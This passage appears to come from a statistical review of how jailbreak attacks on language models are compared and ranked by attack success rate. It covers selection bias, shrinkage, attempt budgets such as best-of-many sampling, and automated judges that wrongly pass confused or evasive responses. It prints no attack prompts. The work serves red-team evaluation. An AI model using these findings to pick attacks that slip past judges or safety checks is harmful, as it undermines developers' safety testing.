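Bakshi and colleagues keep the conditional guarantee for each winner but avoid the very long intervals by randomizing the selection. The evaluator draws attack j with probability proportional to exp(score(j)/t), where the temperature t controls how often a lower-scoring attack wins. The evaluator sets t from the largest acceptable average loss in score. If the evaluator allowed an average loss of up to half the standard deviation of the scores, the draw would pick the top one of the ten attacks about 80% of the time and the runner-up about 14%.

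The random draw helps because no score guarantees that an attack will be selected or rules it out, so the distribution of the winner's score has no sharp truncation point. In one simulation, the standard conditional intervals were almost six times as long as the randomized ones. Zoom intervals were also longer than the randomized ones, and they contained the true value too rarely when Bakshi and colleagues counted only the cases in which a given winner was selected. However, with a random draw, a report may name an attack that did not have the highest score, which would be hard to defend to a developer who can see the table.

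### Scoring the winner on fresh prompts

An evaluator can avoid all of these corrections by running the top attack again on new prompts from the same population. Because the new prompts were not used to choose the attack, luck in the first test cannot inflate the new score, and the usual interval is valid. If the attack succeeds on 52 of 100 new prompts, the estimate is 0.52 and the interval is 0.42 to 0.62.

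The second test adds little work if new prompts are available, since it takes 100 attack runs and the original comparison took 1,000. The prompts have to be new because collecting new responses to the old ones would still include any unusually easy prompts that helped the attack rank first.

Testing the winner on fresh prompts corrects its score, but if the wrong attack won the first test, the corrected score is for the wrong attack. The lower end of the new interval is still useful as a lower bound on the strongest attack's strength, because that attack is at least as strong as the one that won.

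When no new prompts are available, the evaluator can split the existing ones. If 50 prompts are used to choose the top attack and the other 50 to score it, the standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.071 and the interval extends 0.139 on either side of the estimate. This interval is about as wide as the Bonferroni interval, which uses all 100 prompts for both choosing and scoring.

Splitting also makes the choice worse. If two attacks have true scores four points apart and their estimates have independent errors, the evaluator picks the weaker attack 29% of the time with 100 prompts and 34% of the time with 50. In the job-training simulations by Andrews and colleagues, using half of the data to choose a site reduced the chosen site's true effect by $514 on average, or more than a quarter. They also show that ordinary splitting wastes information, because the half used to choose the winner is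 still informative about its strength, and they derive more precise methods that use both halves.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the precision lost by splitting the data. The evaluator picks the top attack on one half and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. If the evaluator picks a different attack on each half, the average doesn't describe either of them.

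Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulations with two treatments, and none was best in every case. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were equally good, and the uncorrected score had the least when they were far apart. In between, cross-fitting was better for estimating the true score of the observed winner at small and moderate differences, and a bootstrap correction was better for estimating the true score of the treatment that was actually best. The uncorrected ranking was the best way to choose a treatment whenever the choice mattered. An evaluator can therefore use all the prompts to pick an attack and a different method to estimate its strength.

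### Shrinkage

The methods described so far use the other attacks only to work out how selection affected the top score. Shrinkage also uses their scores as evidence of what is typical. If ten similar attacks score about 0.50 on average, a score of 0.58 is more likely to be a lucky result from an attack near 0.50 than an unlucky one from an attack near 0.66.

The ten scores have a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.0030. Random error alone would produce a variance of about 0.0025, so only 0.0005 remains for real differences between the attacks. That is one sixth of the observed variance, and shrinkage keeps one sixth of each score's distance from the mean:

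0.50 + (0.0005/0.0030) × (0.58 − 0.50) = 0.513.

The runner-up falls from 0.56 to 0.51, and the lowest attack rises from 0.42 to 0.487. In the five-attack example, the scores are much further apart than random error would produce, so shrinkage keeps about 97% of each score's distance from the mean, and A falls only from 0.80 to 0.795.

This calculation assumes independent errors. If the attacks are tested on the same prompts, the error they share adds nothing to the variance between scores, so the evaluator should subtract 0.0025 × (1 − r) instead of 0.0025, where r is the correlation between the attacks' errors. With r = 0.5, real differences would account for 0.00175 of the variance, and the top score would fall only to 0.547.

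### Bayesian rank probabilities

Shrinkage is a simple form of Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior distribution describing how true scores vary among attacks and updates it with the test results to get a posterior distribution. Here the prior is normal, with mean 0.50 and variance 0.0005, both estimated from the data. The posterior for the top attack is normal with mean 0.513 and standard deviation 0.020, which gives a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.55.

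Many Bayesians argue that this interval needs no further correction for selection. The ten scores already determine which attack won, so learning the winner adds no information. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), this argument holds if the true scores vary according to the prior and the evaluator then selects on the results. It fails if someone tests one attack many times and keeps only the results that pass a threshold, because all those results share a single true score.

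The posterior also gives the probability of each rank. A computer draws a true score for each attack from its posterior, ranks the ten draws, and repeats this many times. The share of repetitions in which an attack comes first estimates the probability that it is the strongest. That probability is only about 23% for the top attack in the example, and about 2% even for the attack with the lowest score. Simulating around the raw scores, which gave unreliable rank intervals earlier, would put the top attack first in about 40% of draws. The posterior gives a lower figure because shrinkage removes the spread in scores that random error explains.

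In the five-attack example, attack A has about a 99% probability of being the strongest, although its simultaneous rank interval runs from 1 to 2. These results are compatible because the intervals must hold for all five attacks at once, whatever their true scores are, while the 99% depends on the prior being right. Many developers will find the Bayesian result easier to use because it is a probability for this particular comparison rather than for a long run of repeated evaluations.

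### Treating the attacks as one population

The main objection to shrinkage is that it treats the attacks as draws from one population, but evaluators seldom choose attacks that way. If nine attacks are variants of an old method and the tenth is a new idea, there is little reason to pull the tenth attack's score towards the average of the other nine.

The choice of which attacks to include can also change the estimates. If the evaluator had left out the four lowest-scoring attacks, the remaining six would have had a mean of 0.537 and a variance below 0.0025. Shrinkage would then have given all six the same estimate, 0.537, raising the top attack's estimate from 0.513 even though its own results had not changed.

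Ten attacks also provide little information about how much true scores vary. With normal scores and independent errors, a 95% interval for this variance runs from 0 to about 0.0075. Across that range, the estimate for the top attack goes from 0.50 to 0.56. The posterior interval from 0.47 to 0.55 does not account for this uncertainty, so it is too narrow.

Andrews and colleagues found that the problem can be severe in simulations based on the neighbourhood data. They estimated a normal prior from the results and computed Bayesian intervals for the selected neighbourhoods. Coverage ranged from 1% to just over 80% across commuting zones, and was lower on average where the normal distribution fitted badly. Those zones had far more than ten neighbourhoods, so having more entries doesn't correct a prior of the wrong shape.

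Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, respond to this objection with what they call hybrid shrinkage. (It is unrelated to the hybrid intervals above.) Ordinary shrinkage removes the same fraction of every distance from the centre, so it reduces exceptional scores by the largest amounts. Hybrid shrinkage gives each result its own prior variance,

v = (d² + V)/4,

where d is the score's distance from the centre of the prior and V is the variance of true effects, estimated from past experiments. The method keeps the fraction v/(v + SE²) of the distance. As d grows, v grows with its square and the correction fades to nothing.

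For the top attack, d is 0.08 and V is 0.0005, so hybrid shrinkage keeps 41% of the distance and gives an estimate of 0.533, compared with 0.513 under ordinary shrinkage. The difference is much larger for an attack that scores far above the rest. Suppose V came from earlier evaluations and a new attack scored 0.80, with a standard error of 0.04. Ordinary shrinkage would reduce the score to 0.57, but hybrid shrinkage would reduce it only to 0.78.

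In simulations, Mudd and colleagues tested priors with the wrong mean or too few extreme values, and in some cases selected on a second measure that the analysis ignored. Hybrid shrinkage had less bias and a smaller mean squared error than the uncorrected score in all cases. Ordinary shrinkage was still better than hybrid shrinkage when the prior was correct. They also used the first results of 167 online experiments at Meta to predict the results when the company repeated them on new samples. The average error was 12% lower with ordinary shrinkage than with the uncorrected results, and 21% lower with hybrid shrinkage.

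This is good evidence that a moderate correction can work even when the results don't come from a normal population. It answers only part of the objection, because the evaluator still has to choose a centre and a V. Meta has a long record of similar experiments, most of which had little effect, so zero is a natural centre. Attack success rates have no natural centre, and an evaluator with a single table of ten attacks has no past results to estimate V from.

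The extra flexibility also brings back some of the winner's curse. The size of the correction depends on the observed score, so a lucky high score is corrected less. For ten attacks that all had a true success rate of 0.50, hybrid shrinkage with the same centre and V would reduce the average top score of 0.577 to about 0.53, which is still three percentage points too high. Ordinary shrinkage would reduce it to about 0.513.

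## Settling what is measured before ranking

Shrinkage, conditional intervals and fresh prompts all correct for luck, on the assumption that an attack's observed score would settle on the right value if the evaluator ran enough prompts. Some researchers think this assumption is the weakest part of most attack comparisons, and want evaluators to check it before computing any intervals. Their main argument is that adding prompts reduces sampling error, but not errors in the judge or differences in how the evaluator ran the attacks.

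These other errors can also be much larger. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval for attack A is 11 percentage points wide. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with small changes to the implementation, such as the message format or the numerical precision, its ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, though some of that spread may be sampling error. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack whose ASR fell from 96.0% to 2.7% when the judge was changed, a drop too large for sampling error to explain.

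### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues make the most complete version of this argument. An ASR estimates a probability, and they hold that this probability has no definite meaning until the evaluator specifies a threat model, which has three parts:

- The success criteria define which responses count as the undesirable behaviour.
- The goal distribution is the population of requests that the prompts are meant to represent.
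- The conditions cover what the attacker knows, can access and can spend.

The evaluator also needs a rule for combining several attempts on one prompt into a single result. Together, these choices define the true score described in earlier sections.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison of ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the two underlying probabilities would support the claim the evaluator wants to make. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR measure its underlying probability, so the prompts have to represent the goal distribution and the judge has to apply the success criteria correctly.

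Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate incoherence with a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The new treatment could look better only because its patients had less time to die, and enrolling more patients would not fix this. No medical journal would accept such a trial, but they find comparisons of the same kind in well-known papers on attacks.

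Chouldechova and colleagues also find prompts that don't represent the intended population. One large study used 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, and it reported a very high ASR for political activities. When they checked the ten prompts in that category against the policy text, only one clearly asked for something forbidden, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. This weakens a claim about how safe a model is more than it weakens a ranking of attacks, because every attack gets the same ten prompts. But a prompt that the model would answer anyway can't be used to tell a strong attack from a weak one.

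### One attempt or the best of many

Evaluators often let an attack try several times on each prompt, and count the prompt as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.2, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The ASR now estimates this probability instead of p, though the attack is no stronger.

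An evaluator can't convert one quantity into the other from the ASR alone, because the conversion depends on how the successes are spread across prompts. Three invented attacks show how much this matters.

| Attack | Chance of success per attempt | ASR, one attempt | ASR, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 on every prompt | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Y | 0.4 on half the prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.20 | 0.50 |
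| Z | 1 on a quarter of the prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Z is the strongest attack with one attempt and the weakest with ten, so the evaluator can't say which attack is strongest without first fixing the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed the same effect in an experiment on 100 prompts. They collected 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings for how the model samples words, and later added two more settings. For one of the models, the ASR for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all the settings. The ASR for the best of 49 responses was much higher and rose under settings that made the responses more varied. Those settings lowered the chance of success on many prompts but gave a small chance to prompts that previously had almost none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-response ASR, but over 49 attempts, a small chance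 on many more prompts produced many more successes.

The experiment responded to a published comparison in which a new attack had an ASR of 0.89 and an established one had 0.31. The new attack could use the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the established attack had a single response. With 392 attempts, even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt will work at least once 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but these two figures are not evidence that it is.

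A fair baseline would give the unmodified prompts as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on the 160 prompts mentioned above, with 50 responses each, and got an ASR of 0.83 without any attack. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had scored 0.88 on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only a rough estimate of what the attack added, but most of that attack's apparent strength could have come from the number of attempts.

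The ranking of two attacks reversed when Nguyen and colleagues changed how many responses each could generate. On one model, an attack that generated up to 25 responses per prompt led an attack that generated one by 64% to 32%. When each was allowed at most five, the first attack trailed by 16% to 66%. The change also cut the first attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

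Sampling error is unlikely to explain either lead. Each comparison used 50 prompts. If the two scores have independent errors, the first lead is 3.4 standard errors and the second is 5.9, both above the 3.03 that a simultaneous comparison of eight attacks would require. An evaluator who had run only one version could have published a statistically sound order opposite to the one from the other version, and both orders could be right for their own conditions.

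For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the ASR at several attempt budgets instead of one. They add that attacks given the same number of responses can still use different amounts of compute, because some also run other models or long computations to prepare each attempt.

### Judge errors that differ between attacks

Suppose now that the attacks have the same attempts and suitable prompts, and only the judge is imperfect. Let t be the share of real successes that the judge passes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. If the true ASR is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the observed ASR will average

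t × α + f × (1 − α).

Take two attacks, G and H, that both have a true ASR of 0.50. The judge detects 90% of real successes for both. It wrongly passes 5% of G's failures and 25% of H's, perhaps because H tends to produce confused answers that sound compliant. The observed ASRs are then

G: 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.475

H: 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.575.

H appears to lead by ten points, the same as A's lead over B in the five-attack example. Judge errors can also reverse a real difference. If G's true ASR were 0.61, it would be 11 points stronger than H but would still score lower, at 0.569.

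More prompts make H's false lead look more certain. With 200 prompts and a standard error of 0.04, the lead is 2.5 standard errors. With 800 prompts it would be five, and every ranking method in the earlier sections would place H above G with great confidence. Rerunning H on fresh prompts would not expose the error, because the same judge would make the same mistakes. An evaluator who picks the highest score from a long list therefore selects partly for attacks that the judge treats leniently, and this part of the inflation doesn't shrink as prompts are added.

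A judge is much less harmful to a ranking if its error rates are the same for every attack. The observed ASR then rises with the true one as long as t is larger than f, so the order stays right on average, but each gap shrinks to t − f times its true size. With t = 0.90 and f = 0.25 for all attacks, a true gap of 10 points becomes 6.5, and the evaluator needs about 2.4 times as many prompts to detect it.

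We can't answer that question from the judge's overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable models, each with a true ASR of 0.50. The judge is right on 80% of the responses from each, yet the observed ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60, because its errors are mostly missed successes on one model and mostly failures counted as successes on the other. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each attack and each target model.

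A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts would mark 39.5% of prompts as successes after 50 attempts, even if every attempt had failed. This assumes independent errors. Responses to the same prompt are often similar, so the real figure would usually be lower, but a judge that looks accurate on single responses can still be unreliable when one success among many attempts is enough to count.

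### Rankings that changed with the judge

Several studies from 2026 examine how large these errors are in practice. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests, which gives 150 cases per attack. They used three judges. The first was a keyword rule that counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

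One attack succeeded in 144 of the 150 cases under the keyword rule, 94 under the classifier and 4 under the language model. It ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third. Another attack had no successes under the classifier and 56 under the language model, so the judges can't be placed in a single order from lenient to strict.

The judges partly measured different things. The keyword rule measures whether the model refused, while the language-model judge measures whether it helped, and a response can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless. A developer might reasonably care about either. But Nguyen and colleagues also read the leading attack's 50 selected responses on one model and found that 31 only restated the request, which is hard to count as success under any definition.

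In a second experiment, they sent each request unchanged, with no attack, to one model 100 times. For every request, at least one response passed the keyword rule, so the ASR by that rule was 100%. It was 80% when the classifier judged the responses and 50% when the language model did. One author read the responses informally and estimated about 42%.

The study has limits, most of which Nguyen and colleagues state. They did not repeat the full runs, check the language-model judge against independent human labels, or claim that any difference is statistically significant. Some attacks used that same language model to guide their search, which may have favoured them when it judged the results. The classifier also judged only one response per request, chosen by a separate scoring model, so the gap between judges partly reflects how that response was picked. A fall from first place to last is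 too large for these details alone to explain, but the study can't show which ranking is closest to the truth.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the judge by having two kinds of judge score the same responses. They compared a popular scanner's default judges, which mostly apply fixed text rules, with a language model. A scanner is a program that runs many attacks automatically and reports an ASR for each category. Across 25 attack categories and about 23,000 responses from three models, the default judges and the language model disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories and on more than half in six.

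To see which judge was better, Erez and colleagues used another language model as a reference. In the 22 unstable categories, the alternative judge agreed with the reference 89% of the time and the default judges 72%, though the default judges were more accurate in four of those categories. The reference agreed with one human annotator, the study's first author, on 93% of 200 responses. This agreement is reasonable support for the overall comparison but weak evidence for any one category.

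They conclude that the choice of judge can move a reported ASR by up to 33 points in either direction. That margin is the share of responses on which the judge and the reference disagree, so the ASR would move that far only if all the disagreements were in the same direction.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead uses 6,642 human labels covering five attacks on four models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. For the same attack, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% to 58% depending on which model was attacked.

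Those accuracy figures are lower than an evaluator would see on all responses, because the labellers read only responses that another automatic judge had marked as successes. That leaves out the plain refusals that judges usually recognise. The false successes in this sample still matter because they inflate an ASR. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its apparent successes that people had confirmed, and the attack with the highest ASR fell to the lowest. That attack can draw up to 10,000 responses per prompt, which gives the judge many chances to mistake a failure for a success. The correction removes false successes but can't restore real ones that the judge missed, so the new order is also uncertain.

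A panel of judges does not reliably correct the errors of individual judges. On several prompts in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on verdicts that contradicted the human labels. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models was slightly less accurate than the best of the three.

### Carrying judge error into the intervals

With a perfect judge and equal budgets, a ranking would still need intervals, because neither reduces sampling error. With the 50 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues used on each model, an ASR near 0.50 has a 95% interval about 28 percentage points wide. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a significance test as the minimum for a general claim and object only to calling it sufficient.

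The statisticians' further reply is that judge error is itself something an evaluator can estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. People label a sample of responses that the judge has also marked, which gives estimates of t and f. The evaluator then solves the equation above for the true rate:

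corrected ASR = (observed ASR − f) / (t − f).

For G this is (0.475 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.50, and for H it is (0.575 − 0.25)/0.65 = 0.50, so the false lead disappears.

The estimates of t and f have errors of their own, and the interval has to include them. If people label m₁ real successes and m₀ real failures, the standard error of the corrected ASR is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + α² × t(1 − t)/m₁) / (t − f),

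where p is the observed ASR on n prompts and α the corrected one. The first term is the usual sampling error and the other two come from the labels. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 on 1,000 responses, with 200 labels. Intervals around the raw ASR almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of it, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. On real votes between language models, they report that raw judge marks can distort the ranking and that the correction brings it closer to the human one.

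The correction makes the estimates less precise. With 200 prompts and labels for 100 successes and 100 failures per attack, the standard error is 0.047 for G and 0.067 for H. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.082, compared with 0.05 under a perfect judge. Even with unlimited prompts, it would still be 0.046, because the number of labels would still limit precision.

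The correction also depends on t and f being the same in the labelled sample as in the comparison. Lee and colleagues assume that they are, since the evaluator uses the same judge for both, but the evidence above contradicts this assumption for attacks. If an evaluator pooled the labels for G and H and used the average f of 0.15 for both, the corrected ASRs would be 0.433 for G and 0.567 for H, and H's false lead would grow from 10 points to 13. Pooled labels are safe only if the judge's t and f are the same for each attack, so an evaluator who doubts that has to label a separate sample for each one.

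Once people are labelling each attack separately, they may not need the judge. In the example, 200 labels per attack are enough to mark every response by hand, which would give a standard error of 0.05 for the difference instead of 0.082. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using with a fixed number of labels, assuming it can mark unlimited further responses. If it is equally accurate on successes and failures, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps only when the true rate is between about 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier test.

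The correction is therefore most useful when a comparison produces far more responses than people can read. Large attempt budgets produce that many, but the evaluator then needs to know how often the whole procedure is wrong about a prompt, not how often the judge is wrong about a response. To estimate this, people may have to read every response to each prompt in the sample.

An evaluator can compute simultaneous rank intervals from the corrected scores and their covariance matrix instead of the raw ones. The intervals will be wide if the judge is poor, because the correction divides by t − f. If the judge is right 60% of the time on both successes and failures, t − f is 0.2, so the correction multiplies the sampling error by five. With 200 prompts, a 95% interval for a single attack's score would then cover about 70 percentage points, even if t and f were known exactly.

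## Whether the correction costs too much precision

Even with a valid judge and equal budgets, attack rankings are subject to sampling error, and researchers disagree about how cautiously evaluators should treat it. Critics of simultaneous methods say the intervals are often too wide to act on. Supporters answer that rankings without intervals are wrong so often that even a wide interval is an improvement. Most of the evidence comes from rankings of language models, which have the same statistical form as attack comparisons.

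### How often the named winner is the best

The supporters' strongest figures come from *The Leaderboard Lottery*, which uses data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models. When the prompts were resampled, the reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time. The sets from multiple comparisons with the best contained the best model at least 95% of the time but held 8 to 35 models. A simulated version of Chatbot Arena was just as unstable.

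These figures count every wrong winner as an error, even one that is only slightly worse than the best model. Suppose that one of twenty models is a tenth of a point better than the other 19, which are all equal. A benchmark too small to detect a tenth of a point will put the best model first slightly more than 5% of the time. The evaluator will nearly always name the wrong winner, but that model will be only a tenth of a point worse than the best.

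The low success rates also come from naming the top scorer without any test, so they don't show that uncorrected tests are unsafe. Rank verification, for example, needs no correction for the number of attacks when the scores are about equally precise. But testing every pair without correction often finds false differences. If the attacks are equal and their errors independent, the chance of at least one false difference is 29% with five attacks and 63% with ten.

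Most of those false claims concern attacks that are tied or nearly tied. If A truly leads B by two points and the standard error of the difference is four points, an uncorrected 5% test will show B significantly ahead less than 1% of the time. The correction therefore mainly protects against publishing a wrong order among attacks that perform almost equally well.

In simulations, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) found that bootstrap rank intervals were generally narrower than intervals that control the familywise error rate, but had too little coverage in most of the settings tested. Precision also depends on the confidence level. Xu and colleagues group models into tiers whose bootstrap rank intervals share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier held 13 of the 173 models with 80% intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%.

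A comparison of five or ten attacks will rarely be as crowded at the top as a leaderboard with 173 entries. For example, GuidedBench's ten attack methods had many gaps of more than ten points between their scores. The sets of 8 to 35 models are good evidence that an untested first place means little in a crowded field, but they don't predict how wide the intervals will be for a few attacks.

### How many prompts a ranking needs

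The cost of the correction can be worked out in prompts. Let s be the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference between two attacks' results. With n prompts, the observed lead has a standard error of s/√n, and the evaluator declares a difference when the lead exceeds c standard errors. If the true gap is exactly c standard errors, the observed lead will exceed the threshold only half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, because a standard normal variable lies above −0.84 with probability 80%. Setting the gap equal to (c + 0.84) × s/√n and solving for n gives

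n = ((c + 0.84) × s / gap)².

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses this formula for one planned comparison and checks it on three real pairs of models. With the number of questions the formula gave, McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of 1,000 resampled trials.

In the five-attack example, the standard error is 0.04 with 200 prompts, so s is 0.04 × √200, or 0.566. The table gives the number of prompts needed to detect a true gap of five points, using the critical values from the earlier sections for independent and equally precise scores.

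| Attacks | One planned comparison | Multiple comparisons with the best | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,630 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,360 | 2,050 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,540 | 2,460 |

With five attacks, correcting for all pairs requires 63% more prompts to keep an 80% chance of detecting the five-point gap. An evaluator limited to 1,000 prompts would detect it 53% of the time. The critics are right that this is a substantial loss.

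The number of prompts needed depends more on the size of the gap than on the correction. Because the formula squares the gap, halving it from five points to 2.5 quadruples the number of prompts, to about 4,000 for one planned comparison and 6,500 for all pairs among five attacks. With 200 prompts, an evaluator would detect a five-point gap 24% of the time without correction and 7% with it, so the evaluation is too small either way. For 80% power with 200 prompts, the true gap must be at least 11 points for one planned comparison, or 14 points for all pairs.

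Correlation between the attacks lowers s in the same way that it lowers the standard error in Miller's formula for a difference. The formula for s is the same, except that √(p(1 − p)) replaces each attack's standard error, where p is that attack's true score.

Kotawala's worked case has scores of 0.65 and 0.60 and a correlation of 0.3. Other correlations change the answer a great deal.

| Correlation | s | One planned comparison | All pairs, five attacks |
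|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.684 | 1,470 | 2,390 |
| 0.3 | 0.572 | 1,030 | 1,670 |
| 0.6 | 0.433 | 590 | 950 |
| 0.8 | 0.306 | 290 | 480 |

Across 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that a formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the formula for paired samples. Correcting for all 40 comparisons with Bonferroni's method multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11, so using the paired analysis roughly offsets that increase.

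Using a standard calculator can also produce a sample that is too small. In the worked case, three common tools or formulas for separate samples return 736 prompts per attack. A user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gets 515, half the correct number, because the adjustment leaves out the variance of the second attack. Computing s from the prompt-by-prompt differences in a pilot run avoids this mistake.

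### How much the correction changed in practice

Kotawala's 40 comparisons cover five models on four public tests. The paper calls a pair unresolved if the test has too few questions for 80% power at the observed gap. This is stricter than ordinary significance because the lead must reach 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. A's lead over B in the five-attack example would therefore be significant but unresolved.

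| Observed gap | Pairs | Unresolved without correction | Unresolved after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The correction changed the verdict on three pairs out of 40. Even without it, the test was too small to separate any pair with a gap of two points or less. With it, the test could still separate nearly every pair more than five points apart. The critics' complaint therefore applies mainly to the gaps in between. An attack evaluation has far fewer prompts than most of these tests had questions, so the affected gaps would be larger for attacks.

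Results from *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for generating the next part of a story, show the same pattern. It compares 32 systems, or 496 pairs, on 900 story transitions. Before looking at the ranks, the researchers set apart the 12 systems built on three large models. Those 12 did better in all 240 comparisons with the other 20, and every difference remained significant after Holm's correction over the full 496 pairs. The top two systems differed by 0.0196, with an uncorrected 95% interval from −0.0110 to 0.0504. That interval already contains zero, so first place would be undecided even without the correction. By the formula above, detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about 4,500 transitions, even for one planned comparison.

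Other choices can widen intervals much more than the correction does. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala compared the nine neighbouring pairs among ten leading models. Four pairs were unresolved, and correcting for multiple comparisons did not change the number. Treating the test's 14 subjects as clusters raised it to six. Resolving one pair, with a gap of 6.6 points, would have required only 432 independent questions, but the requirement rose to 13,621 after accounting for the gap's concentration in particular subjects.

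Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) isolate this effect in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. They ranked 15 models on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. They built three sets of rank intervals from the same average scores, and the sets differed only in what counted as one independent unit.

The models were clearly separated when each of the 570,000 answers was a unit. When each subject was a unit, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The models separated again when each wording was a unit, even when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 wordings. So subjects gave wider intervals because the models' relative strengths vary from subject to subject, not because there were fewer units.

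All three sets were marginal intervals, so simultaneous correction did not cause their width. The widest set has the broadest scope because it covers how the models would rank on subjects outside the test. Attack prompts usually fall into categories too, such as fraud or harassment, and an evaluator who wants a ranking that holds for new categories has to treat each category as a unit. With only six or seven categories, the intervals will be wide, and narrower ones would not account for the uncertainty about new categories.

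### When a wide interval is the right answer

A wide rank interval is the right result when the data can't settle the order, but it doesn't show that the attacks are equally strong. The interval for the difference is more informative. For B and C in the five-attack example, the simultaneous interval runs from −0.07 to 0.15, so C could be seven points stronger than B or 15 points weaker. To show that two attacks are within five points of each other, the whole interval has to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. That would take about 950 prompts even if the observed difference were zero.

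Very narrow rank intervals can also be unhelpful, because they can separate models whose differences are too small to matter to most users. Neuhof and Benjamini repeated their analysis but counted one model as better than another only if the data showed a lead of more than two percentage points. The rank intervals then overlapped for all three kinds of unit, including the 570,000 answers, which had separated the models before. An evaluator can set such a margin in advance, at the smallest gap that would change which weakness the developer repairs first.

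If the developer only needs to know which attack ranks first, testing only that is better than dropping the correction. With ten attacks, it reduces the number of prompts required from 2,050 to 1,360. It won't settle a crowded comparison, though. *The Leaderboard Lottery* examined only first place and still got sets of 8 to 35 models that could hold it.

Comparing fewer attacks helps mostly by freeing runs for more prompts. Testing ten attacks on 1,000 prompts takes 10,000 runs and gives an all-pairs comparison 80% power to detect a gap of 7.2 points. Testing five attacks on 2,000 prompts takes the same number of runs and lowers that gap to 4.5 points. The smaller critical value accounts for less than a third of that improvement. The evaluator has to choose the five attacks before seeing the results, or from separate pilot data, and may leave out the strongest one.

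A sharper method can also recover some precision without more prompts. In Zrnic and Fithian's tests on model rankings, the zoom correction gave a smaller confidence set for the best model than the full simultaneous correction in every problem but one. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) tests whole orderings of the models instead of separate pairs. Its method confirms every comparison that Bonferroni's correction would confirm from the same evidence. It sometimes confirms more, because some combinations of pairwise results can't occur in any ordering.

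Choosing more informative prompts is riskier. Neuhof and Benjamini removed 27 of the 57 subjects because almost all the models performed alike on them, and reserved 30% of the error allowance for that step. An evaluator could likewise remove categories in which every attack succeeds or every attack fails. The ranking would then apply only to the remaining categories, and the gaps between attacks would look larger than they are over the whole population.

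Better data may also help. Huang et al. (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. They found MT-bench rankings notably more robust, and think this is probably because MT-bench uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts.

### A test on attack data

The formula gives the power lost to the correction. With ten attacks, 200 prompts and a true gap of ten points, an uncorrected test detects the gap about 71% of the time, and a test corrected for all pairs detects it about 25% of the time. At a gap of 20 points both detect it at least 97% of the time, and at two points both nearly always miss it. The dispute therefore depends on how far apart real attacks are, which the formula doesn't give.

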